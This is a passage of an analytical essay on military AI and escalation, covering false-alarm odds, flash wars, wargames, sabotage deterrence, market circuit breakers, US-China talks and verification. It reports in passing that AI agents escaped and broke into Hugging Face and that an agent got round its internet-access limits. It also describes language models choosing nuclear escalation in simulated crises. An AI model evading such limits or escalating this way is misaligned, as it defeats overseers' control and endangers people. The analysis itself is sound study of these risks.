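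Laws or algorithms could enforce such a rule. The paper points to the American DEFCON system, which links levels of threat to prepared military steps. During the Cuban crisis, the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, told his colleagues that the Soviets would notice at once if American forces reduced their alert, and that the alert was using up many spare parts. An algorithm might issue warnings that trigger costly preparations, or use up ammunition without hurting anyone.

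The algorithm would have to measure resolve, which is difficult because no sensor can detect how much a government cares about an island, and ministers may not know themselves until the crisis comes. A government that turned out to lack resolve would also want to override the rule, since following it would announce that the government will give in. If the challenger suspects that an override exists, a signal that is easy to send will no longer work. The paper offers no data on whether a government could bind itself this firmly.

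### One trigger, then two

An automated retaliation system could start a war by mistake if it detects an attack that isn't happening, as Soviet satellites did in 1983. Suppose a system has a 0.5% chance each year of launching on a false alarm. Over 20 years, the chance that it does so at least once is 1 − 0.995^20, or nearly 10%.

If the rival builds a similar system, each will respond to the other's launch, so a mistake by either sets off both. The chance of getting through their combined 40 system-years without a mistake is 0.995 to the power of 40, or about 82%, which leaves an 18% chance of disaster. A state with a perfect system would still face the 10% risk from its rival's.

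This calculation assumes that false triggers are independent and equally likely every year. If the same solar storm would set off both systems, the total is a little below 18%, because some of the failures coincide. Crises raise the total because they bring more false alarms. If one year in ten brings a crisis that raises each system's chance of a false trigger to 3%, each system's average yearly chance rises from 0.5% to 0.75%, and the chance of disaster over 20 years rises from 18% to 26%.

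Nobody knows the true yearly chance of a false launch or a deliberate attack, but an automated system with a 0.5% yearly chance of a false launch is worthwhile only if it cuts the yearly chance of a deliberate attack by more than 0.5 percentage points. If the chance of an attack was only 0.3% to begin with, even perfect deterrence would not make up for the risk.

### The flash-war argument

A flash war is a hypothetical conflict in which automated systems respond to one another faster than people can intervene. For example, one side's system might mistake a movement for an attack and fire. The other side's system fires back, the first system treats this as confirmation of the attack, and the exchange escalates before either government knows it has begun. The name comes from the "flash crash" of 2010, when automated trading helped make American share prices fall and rebound within minutes.

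The Washington think tank CNAS (2021) describes similar ideas among Chinese scholars, who write of a battlefield "singularity", and Americans, who write of "hyperwar". It warns that people might lose control over how a war escalates and find it harder to end. A writer for The Forge, an Australian military website, also thinks automated weapons make unintended escalation more likely, but notes that others disagree because these weapons put fewer soldiers at risk.

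Whether an exchange of fire grows depends on how each side's system replies. Suppose the two sides' drones reply to each other once a second, each time with one and a half times as many shots as they received. The tenth reply to a single shot would be about 58 shots. If each reply is instead half as large as the last, the exchange dies out after a few shots. The two Amazon pricing programs that kept pushing up the price of a book had the first kind of rule. A designer can choose the second kind for his own system, or cap the number of shots it fires, but he can't choose the other side's rule.

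Guns also run out of ammunition, and an army that isn't at the border can't join the fighting within a minute. The argument is therefore most convincing where armed systems already face each other, such as drones along a disputed frontier, or where nothing has to move, as in computer networks. Even there, a fast exchange might only destroy some drones and leave two angry governments in a crisis. Escalating to a general war would normally take human orders, unless the states had automated their larger forces too.

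There is no documented case of two states' automated weapons escalating against each other in this way. In the Patriot accidents of 2003, the aircraft were friendly and nothing fired back. According to *Algorithmic Stability*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, claims about AI and escalation rest on literature reviews, imagined scenarios and illustrative wargames, none of which tests them. The report also says that better information might calm a crisis by reducing uncertainty.

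In 2023, CSIS ran an experiment with 29 people who each had at least ten years' experience in national security. They advised a fictional nuclear state whose ally was in a dispute with a nuclear rival. One group received an intelligence estimate of the rival's AI capabilities, while the other was told only that those capabilities were uncertain. In the first round, each player picked three responses from a list of 24. The two groups' choices did not differ significantly, and over 60% of the players in each group combined several kinds of pressure, such as diplomacy and economic measures.

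With about 15 people in each group, the experiment could have detected only a very large difference. The organisers had also scripted the rival's moves and let people make all the choices, so no fast exchange between machines could have developed. The experiment suggests that uncertainty about a rival's AI doesn't make experienced officials reckless at the start of a crisis, but it can't show what happens when the AI itself fires weapons.

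CSIS also argues that software trained on past events would rarely predict war, because wars are rare. That may hold for a system that estimates a rival's intentions, but it doesn't apply to a gun that automatically returns fire, because the gun makes no such estimate.

### Games with automated forces

RAND ran a wargame for *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020) in which human players commanded forces that included autonomous systems. The speed of those systems led to escalation that the players had not intended. To show resolve, players also changed how much freedom they gave their machines, much as a government might raise its alert level.

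The game suggested that crewed forces may deter better than uncrewed ones. One likely reason is that an attack on a crewed ship kills people and almost obliges their government to respond, while a government can accept the loss of a drone. RAND also expects machines to be worse than people at understanding signals, especially those meant to calm things down. A ship that slows and turns off its radar may be offering peace or preparing an ambush, and software may recognise only the ambush.

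In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) replaced human players with three language models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. They played the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games. Each pair of models met six times, and each model played once against itself. On every turn, both players assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The scenario set a deadline in 12 games, and the other nine could last up to 40 turns.

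| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |

(The table leaves out the three games in which a model played itself.)

Adding a deadline changed GPT-5.2's behaviour more than any other model's. Payne scored actions on a scale where 125 means nuclear signalling, 450 the use of battlefield nuclear weapons and 1,000 all-out nuclear war. In a typical game, GPT-5.2's most aggressive action scored 175 without a deadline and 900 with one. In one game it held back for 18 turns and then, on the last turn, chose a wide nuclear campaign that it described as "strictly limited to military targets". In another, Claude was close to victory on turn 11 of 12 and treated GPT-5.2's earlier restraint as a sign of weakness. GPT-5.2 then threatened an all-out nuclear attack and won.

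Threats did little to deter opponents in these games. After an action at the nuclear level, the opponent backed off only 25% of the time. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing. Battlefield nuclear weapons appeared in 95% of the games.

All-out nuclear attacks occurred three times, all in games with a deadline. Gemini chose one deliberately. The other two came from a rule that imitated accidents by occasionally replacing a player's action with a more violent one. GPT-5.2 had picked actions scored 950 and 725, and the rule raised both to 1,000, the score for an all-out nuclear attack. In such cases, the opponent saw the attack but could not know that it was an accident.

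The deadlines in Payne's games limited the number of turns, not the time the models had to think, so a losing model had advance notice of its last chance. The results therefore don't show that having less time to think makes AI models dangerous. The games with deadlines also had different stories, including fear of a first strike and the survival of a regime, and Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the effect of a deadline from that of the story.

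The scoring also encouraged escalation. On each turn, the player that chose the more aggressive action usually gained territory, and a big enough lead ended the game. A player facing defeat on the final turn lost nothing extra by using nuclear weapons, because the game did not simulate the aftermath. People in real nuclear crises have behaved very differently, and no state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945.

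Neither study predicts what governments would do. RAND's was a single exploratory exercise with imagined weapons, and its players knew nobody would die. The language models in Payne's study had no generals, allies or voters to persuade, and he notes that nobody proposes giving such models control of nuclear weapons. Payne's study had 21 games, so a few different results would change the percentages a great deal, and newer models may play differently.

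The results matter more for governments that take advice from such models. In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) compared language models with 107 national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. According to Payne, they found that the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts and very sensitive to how the scenario was framed. League and Dawson (2026), who also ran a simulated border crisis with AI players, say in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* that nobody yet knows what causes the escalation. It could be the models' training or the rules of the games, and only the training would still affect a model advising a government in a real crisis.

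### Threatening to sabotage a rival's AI

States might also use deterrence to stop a rival from gaining a decisive lead in AI. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, proposed this in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They argue that a state with AI far more capable than people could dominate every other state, or could lose control of the AI and endanger everyone. Rivals would therefore have strong reasons to sabotage any project to build such AI before it succeeded.

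Hendrycks and his co-authors describe a stand-off in which rival states can sabotage each other's AI projects. They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. A state might begin by spying on a rival's project and secretly corrupting its training runs. If that failed, it could attack the power supply and cooling of the data centres, and finally bomb them. Hendrycks and his co-authors think that this threat already exists to some extent. They want states to make the stand-off more stable by stating clearly what would provoke sabotage, building data centres away from cities and letting rivals verify what they are doing.

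This is mainly deterrence by denial, because the state expects its project to fail. But denial alone has to be very reliable when the prize is large. Suppose a state would gain 10 from dominance and lose 2 if its project were ruined. It will try unless its chance of being stopped is above 10 ÷ 12, or 83%. If the rival has an 80% chance of discovering the project and an 80% chance of then wrecking it, the chance of being stopped is only 64%, which is too low to deter the state. If punishment raises the loss to 20, because the rival also attacks other facilities or cuts off trade, a 33% chance is enough.

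Critics doubt that rivals would know when to act. Unlike a missile silo, which is visible from space, an important advance in AI may be a few hundred lines of code. Hendrycks and his colleague Adam Khoja reply that deterrence doesn't require perfect knowledge, and that AI companies are poorly protected against spies. The largest data centres are also difficult to hide because they use as much electricity as a city, but a satellite picture doesn't show what their computers are doing.

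It is also unclear where ordinary development ends and a bid for dominance begins. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest drawing the line at AI systems that improve AI without people directing the research. That is clearer than "superintelligence", but companies already automate parts of their research, and a rival would have to judge from outside how much people still do. Drawing the line earlier gives rivals more time to act, but it will produce more false alarms, each of which could lead to an attack on a harmless project.

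Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, two AI policy researchers, argue that deterrence by mutual sabotage probably wouldn't work, partly because sabotage may only delay a project. The project's owner can keep copies of the model, repair the data centre and protect it better. The Stuxnet attack on Iran supports their argument. The malicious software, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, wrecked about 1,000 uranium centrifuges around 2010, but Iran replaced them and went on enriching. Supporters of this kind of deterrence can answer that a rival could repeat the sabotage, and that a year's delay might give the two sides enough time to negotiate.

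Iran had no nuclear weapons with which to answer Stuxnet, but the United States and China both do, so a threat to bomb their data centres is hard to believe. Carrying it out would risk nuclear retaliation, which is why de Gaulle doubted the American promise to defend Paris. Secret sabotage is safer to carry out, but it is a poor warning because the victim may mistake it for an equipment fault and carry on.

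The Cold War comparison is also weaker if AI research speeds up. A state could wait under mutual assured destruction because it could still retaliate after an attack, whereas sabotage under MAIM is useless once the rival's project has succeeded. Suppose a project needs eight weeks to get from the first visible signs to a decisive lead, spies take five weeks to notice those signs, and sabotage takes two weeks to carry out. That leaves one week to decide whether to attack a nuclear power. A state could save time by planting malicious software in the rival's data centres years in advance, but a rival that found the software would have good reason to think an attack had already begun.

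## Can rivals agree to slow the contest down?

A government with one week to decide whether to attack a nuclear power would be safer if both sides had agreed beforehand to slow the contest down. Such an agreement is hard to make and keep because no authority stands above states. In share trading, by contrast, an exchange can delay every order it receives and a regulator can halt trading across a whole country, so markets are a good place to study what slowing down achieves when nobody can opt out.

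### Five seconds in May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, an American fund manager used a program to sell about $4.1 billion of futures contracts that track the S&P 500 index of large American companies. *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*, a report by staff of the SEC and the futures regulator, the CFTC, explains that the program was set to sell 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever the price. It sold 75,000 contracts in 20 minutes, while an earlier sale of that size had taken more than five hours.

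High-frequency trading firms bought many of the contracts and resold them to one another. In 14 seconds they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. The fund's program counted all these trades as volume. If two firms double the volume by trading the same contracts back and forth, a rule to sell 9% of volume doubles the fund's selling, even though no new buyer has appeared.

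At 28 seconds past 2.45, an automatic rule at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped trading in the contract for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and then began to recover. The pause was too short for a person to work out what was going wrong, but it interrupted the chain of programs reacting to each other and gave new buyers' orders time to arrive.

One crash can't show whether the price would have recovered without the pause. But the fund's program was still selling after the pause, so the recovery did not depend on the sale ending. The pause covered only the futures. Many firms had withdrawn their offers to buy individual shares, and some of those shares kept falling on other exchanges. A few traded at one cent and others at $100,000. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades.

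### Circuit breakers and the rush to sell

American regulators responded with circuit breakers that apply on every exchange at once. Nobody may trade a large company's shares more than 5% above or below their average price over the previous five minutes, with wider limits for smaller companies. If the price stays at the limit for 15 seconds, trading in that share stops for five minutes. Regulators also tightened the older rules for the whole market. A 7% fall in the S&P 500 from the previous day's close now stops all share trading for 15 minutes, a 13% fall stops it again, and a 20% fall stops it for the rest of the day.

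The prospect of a trading halt can cause the fall that the halt is meant to prevent. If trading stops when the market is down 7%, an investor who needs cash today may sell at 6% for fear of being unable to sell later, and such sales can push the market down to 7%. Economists call this the magnet effect.

China provides the best-known example. On 4 January 2016 its exchanges began halting trading for 15 minutes if the market fell 5% and closing for the day if it fell 7%. The market reached both limits that day. On 7 January it fell 5% within 15 minutes of opening, then reached 7% a minute or two after trading resumed. Regulators suspended the rule that night.

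The two Chinese limits were only two percentage points apart, so anyone who returned after the first halt had good reason to expect the second within minutes. The first two American limits, at 7% and 13%, are six points apart. In March 2020, as the pandemic spread, the American market hit the first limit on four days but never reached the second. A working group of exchanges and trading firms reviewed those halts in 2021 and found no significant magnet effect, though the exchanges were judging their own rules and the group had only four halts to study. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, by Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, uses a mathematical model to argue that prices become more volatile near a limit. Both may be right if the effect is small when the next limit is far away.

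Before a ceasefire, armies can behave like those sellers. About 2,700 soldiers died on the last day of the First World War, many of them after their commanders had learned that the fighting would stop at 11 o'clock.

### Taking away the reward for being first

Circuit breakers interrupt a fast contest but don't make traders any less eager to be first. Eric Budish, who helped measure the trading races in London, had earlier proposed, with Peter Cramton and John Shim, a way to change that. Their paper, *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (2015), examined a futures contract traded in Chicago and a fund traded in New York, both of which track the S&P 500. When the price of one moves, the other briefly lags, and a trader who buys the cheaper one and sells the more expensive one makes an almost certain profit.

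Traders can profit when the price of a stock-index future in Chicago briefly diverges from that of a fund in New York tracking the same index. The median gap lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 and 7 in 2011, but the median profit in each gap hardly changed. Faster computers only meant that somebody took the profit sooner. One company spent about $300 million on a straighter cable between the two cities, which cut the round trip from 16 milliseconds to 13, but firms that rent the same cable gain no advantage over each other.

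Budish and his co-authors propose that exchanges hold frequent batch auctions. The exchange collects orders for, say, 100 milliseconds, then matches them all at a single price. In the earlier example, a firm was offering shares at £10.00 when news had made them worth £10.01. In a batch auction, several buyers in the same batch would have to outbid one another, so the price would rise to about £10.01 and the firm would lose almost nothing.

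Suppose one buyer is 5 microseconds faster than another. That lead matters only if the news arrives at the very end of a batch, when the faster order can still get in and the slower one can't. A batch of 100 milliseconds lasts 100,000 microseconds, so the lead matters in 5 ÷ 100,000 of cases, or 0.005%. With a one-millisecond batch, it would matter in 0.5% of cases.

An investor saving for retirement would never notice the wait between batches. But if one exchange used batches while another traded continuously, traders could keep racing on the continuous one. Taiwan's stock exchange matched orders in batches every few seconds until March 2020, when it switched to the continuous trading that most large exchanges use.

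### Delays that help some traders

Some exchanges have tried a simpler delay. IEX, an American exchange, delays messages by 350 microseconds by sending them through 38 miles of coiled cable. This makes a difference because IEX can update some of its customers' orders without the delay, so their prices change before a faster trader can exploit the old ones. If every order waited equally long, the orders would arrive in the same sequence and the fastest trader would still win. Edwin Hu (2018), in *Intentional Access Delays, Market Quality, and Price Discovery*, found no sign that the delay had harmed the wider market, and some measures improved.

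In 2015 the Canadian exchange TSX Alpha began to impose a delay of one to three milliseconds on orders that accept an existing offer, while letting many of the firms that make offers change them at once. These firms could watch prices elsewhere and withdraw their offers before a buyer's order arrived. *The Value of a Millisecond* (Chen, Foley and colleagues, 2017) found that the delay raised costs for investors on other exchanges. *Speed Segmentation on Exchanges* (Anderson and colleagues, 2018), a Bank of Canada study, found no evidence of higher costs across the market. In 2020 the SEC rejected a similar plan from an American exchange, Cboe EDGA, because the exchange had not shown that favouring one group of traders was fair.

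States that wanted to slow each other down would argue over whose moves should wait. They would probably agree that attacks should be slow and defences fast, but a missile battery can be used for either.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

In November 2024 President Joe Biden and China's leader, Xi Jinping, affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement covers the final order but not the warnings that lead to it. A leader who had 15 minutes to decide and a single recommendation from an AI system would still be complying with it.

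After Xi met President Trump at the White House in September 2026, the US and China said they would set up a communication channel for AI incidents and hold regular talks on AI, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release.

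Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said the next day that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made by AI. In the same interview, quoted in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he also put it more narrowly, saying that neither country should launch a "major military operation" without a human involved. That version would let a patrol of armed drones fire by itself. In a more general Chinese account, Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi called for the two countries to guard against AI's risks and keep it under human control.

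"Involved" could mean that a human must approve each action (in the loop) or only supervises and can step in (on the loop). Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how the understanding will work. Trump also announced "joint guardrails" on AI, but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of what they would be or when anyone would negotiate them. On the same trip, Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin met together for the first time and agreed only to keep talking about nuclear risks.

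### When to pick up the phone

The incident channel is the most concrete of these promises. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology analyst Paul Triolo suggests that an AI agent breaking into computers in either country could trigger a call. Each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would have to agree on which incidents are serious enough to pass on. He thinks they would also need technical staff for the job. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the channel to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

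A warning can arrive too late to help. Suppose a company notices within 30 minutes that its agents have escaped, spends an hour confirming it, and tells its government, which takes two more hours to decide to call. The warning then arrives three and a half hours after the escape. That would have been soon enough to help Hugging Face, where the intruder stayed for about two and a half days, but not David Kennedy's client, whose attackers needed 14 minutes. The company also has to know that the agents are its own, which OpenAI at first did not.

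A communication channel also works only if the other side answers. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. A channel between technical staff might be more likely to stay open during a dispute than one between ministers, though Triolo says its survival will depend on how well it protects sensitive information. A government may hesitate to report an accident if doing so would also reveal what its best models can do.

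### Votes at the United Nations

The UN General Assembly can't impose a delay, because its disarmament resolutions are not binding, but governments have to take a public position when they vote. The UN's *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain* records the disarmament committee's 2024 vote on military AI, and the UN's *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025) records the full Assembly's votes a year later.

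| Subject | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military AI, committee vote, 2024 | 165 | 2 | 6 |
| Military AI, full Assembly, 2025 | 167 | 5 | 5 |
| AI in nuclear command, full Assembly, 2025 | 118 | 9 | 44 |

North Korea and Russia cast the two votes against in 2024. The United States, Israel and Burundi joined them in 2025.

The nuclear resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), divided governments more. Six of the nine states with nuclear weapons voted against it: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea. The American, British and French governments did so even though they had promised in 2022 to keep people in control of nuclear decisions. One possible reason is that the resolution covers the whole of "command, control and communications systems", while the 2024 statement by Biden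 and Xi concerned only the decision to use the weapons.

At a conference in December 2026, 75 states that want to abolish nuclear weapons called on the nuclear powers to keep those weapons under full human control. All nine nuclear powers stayed away from the conference, according to ETV Bharat, an Indian news outlet.

### An agreement about incidents

States may find it easier to agree on how their machines should behave than on which machines they may own. In the 1960s American and Soviet warships often passed dangerously close to each other. The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 required captains to keep clear of the other side's ships, use agreed signals and avoid simulating attacks, but it did not make either navy give up any ships. Officers from the two navies met every year to review what had gone wrong.

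In its 2021 report on AI and stability, the think tank CNAS suggested a similar agreement for autonomous systems. Diplomats call such steps confidence-building measures because they reduce misunderstandings without limiting weapons. CNAS also suggested marking autonomous vehicles and keeping them out of some areas.

An instruction to keep clear has to be put into numbers for a program, which can't interpret it as a captain would. Two navies might agree, for example, that an uncrewed boat must stay 500 metres from the other side's ships, broadcast a signal that nobody is on board, and fire only if fired at. If a boat then comes within 400 metres, it has broken a known rule, and the other navy can complain before anyone shoots. But a hostile navy can still repeatedly send its boats to 501 metres without breaking the rule.

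An agreement could also limit how strongly machines respond to each other. In the last section's example of a flash war, each side's drones fired 1.5 shots for every shot they received. If one side cuts this to 0.5, each full round multiplies the fire by 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, and the exchange dies out. The same happens whenever the product of the two sides' multipliers is less than 1. But the side with the smaller multiplier receives more fire than it returns, so each side will want the other to hold back.

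In *The Politics of Speed*, a United Nations University essay, Tshilidzi Marwala calls for "deliberate friction". He wants regulators to monitor how fast military AI responds, limit how quickly it can retrain itself without human oversight, and add checks before it acts in diplomacy, strategic planning and nuclear command. The checks are meant to give people time to notice that two systems are provoking each other, but Marwala doesn't test whether they would, or explain why a state that fears a fast rival would accept them.

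### Geneva, November 2026

Governments have been discussing autonomous weapons in Geneva for more than a decade, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. A treaty that required human control would limit the speed of these weapons, because none could select and attack targets faster than a person could supervise it.

Their expert group told the United Nations that it had adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, before the convention's review conference opened on 16 November. By 4 September, the group had agreed on elements of a possible set of rules, but not on whether the rules should be binding. The draft text in March included the phrase "context appropriate human judgment and control", according to ThePrint. This wording leaves room for argument about what is appropriate, as does the similar American requirement for "appropriate levels of human judgment".

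Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted the conference to start negotiating a binding agreement. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, counted more than 95 countries in favour of a treaty. Khaama Press, relaying Reuters, reported that the United States, Russia and Israel were opposed. The convention works by consensus, so any one of its 128 members can block a decision.

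The conference ended early on 21 November with a compromise. The experts will spend 2027 and 2028 developing an "instrument", which could be anything from a treaty to a list of recommendations, and in 2028 they will recommend whether to make it binding. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* quotes the conference's president, Julien Thoni, as saying that some delegations rejected the word "negotiate", so the others settled for "develop".

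Supporters of a treaty argue that the person who activates an autonomous weapon may not know whom it will attack, or when and where. That makes it hard to protect civilians and to hold anyone responsible. The UN human rights office also fears that armed groups and criminals will get hold of these weapons. Opponents argue, as Anews explains, that the existing laws of war already apply to autonomous weapons and are sufficient. Russia, the United States and other leading developers also want more freedom to build them, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026).

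Existing law forbids attacks on civilians, whether a person or a machine selects the target. But it sets no minimum time for a decision, and a weapon can be used lawfully even if it fires faster than anyone can follow. A government concerned mainly about flash wars therefore has a reason to want new rules, even if it thinks existing law protects civilians well enough.

The last review conference, in 2021, ended similarly. It gave the experts ten days of talks in 2022 to "consider proposals", and Human Rights Watch, in *Killer Robots* (2021), blamed Russia, the United States, India and Israel for blocking negotiations. The 2026 mandate is longer and specifies what the talks should produce. That is why the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, could call it a "significant achievement", though she admitted that the secretary-general had wanted a binding agreement by the end of the year.

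Supporters could leave the convention and write a treaty without the countries that object, as others did for landmines and cluster munitions. There are enough of them to do so. In October 2026, according to Anews, 163 states backed a call in the General Assembly's disarmament committee to negotiate an instrument. Such a treaty might make autonomous weapons less respectable, but it would not slow the armies that refused to sign. Members may also leave when they feel threatened, as several European countries recently left the landmine treaty because they fear Russia.

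### Companies that want to slow their own race

AI developers have also asked for a slower contest. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed three steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier*: outside evaluators working inside each company, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed and promised to do the same. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta suggested that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, although Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety concerns.

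So far, companies have slowed down mainly on their own and after something went wrong. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a two-week pause in part of the company's training in August, following the attack on Hugging Face. In September, OpenAI paused training and other work with its most capable models after an agent got round the limits on its internet access, according to the Press Trust of India. By early October, no group of companies had announced a shared limit on how fast they would develop AI.

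A company that stops alone loses ground to those that don't. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to stop development whenever its safeguards were inadequate, Transformer reported in *The end of voluntary pauses*. The company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Ten days after Amodei published his essay, Anthropic released a new model, Claude Opus 5.5.

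Unlike states, American companies have a common authority, their government, which could impose the same limit on all of them, as a regulator does on stock exchanges. OpenAI asked for mandatory national safety rules in September. Later that month, six companies signed an accord at the White House that provides for internal controls and outside auditors, but it is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court.

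An American limit would not bind Chinese companies. Bessent said in November that American laboratories must keep their lead because it is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, quoted by VOA, thinks China is behind but close enough to believe it can catch up. In the model by Stafford and colleagues, a state in that position is most tempted to cut corners, which makes an agreement both more valuable and harder to reach.

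### Checking a delay from outside

Governments will hesitate to slow down if they can't tell whether their rivals have done so. Arms inspectors can count missiles, and satellites can photograph silos. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI can't be counted so easily. A drone that waits five seconds for approval looks like one that doesn't. Inspectors could watch a demonstration, but the owner could install different software afterwards.

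Human control is even harder to check, because a person can be present and contribute nothing. Inspectors could see that the Patriot crew had a way to hold fire, but not that the crew had no independent information. They would learn more from a record of how long officers take to approve each attack. If half the approvals come within a second, the officers are not giving those attacks much thought. Marwala recommends keeping such records in a form that auditors can read. But an army would be reluctant to show its rival how it chooses targets, and it could edit the records before sharing them.

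Inspectors could instead check that weapons carry the approved software. Engineers can reduce any program to a short code, called a hash, that changes if anyone alters the program. If a state secretly removed the delay from 5% of its drones, inspectors who checked the hashes of 20 drones chosen at random would have a 64% chance of finding at least one altered drone (1 − 0.95^20). With 60 drones, the chance would be 95%. The check works only if the state shows inspectors all its drones and can't fake the reading, and if someone has already confirmed that the approved program includes the delay.

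Rendall and colleagues mention that advanced AI might help monitor arms agreements, for example by searching satellite images. Each side would then have to trust the monitoring software, which its rival may have built or tampered with.

Physical delays are easier to see. In September 1991 President George H. W. Bush took American bombers off alert, and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev responded within days with similar steps. Crews need hours to bring nuclear weapons out of storage and load them, and satellites may detect the work. No software update can shorten it to a few seconds. States could create a similar delay for armed drones by storing their ammunition separately, but in a crisis each side would fear being the last to reload.

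Imperfect monitoring can keep an agreement going in quiet years. If a state would gain 2 units by cheating but lose 20 if caught, because the agreement would collapse, a 10% chance of detection is enough to cancel the expected gain. In a crisis, the same state may think that removing the agreed delay would gain it 30 units by saving its forces from a first strike. Even certain detection would not stop it then, unless the delay were physical and took longer to remove than the crisis lasted.
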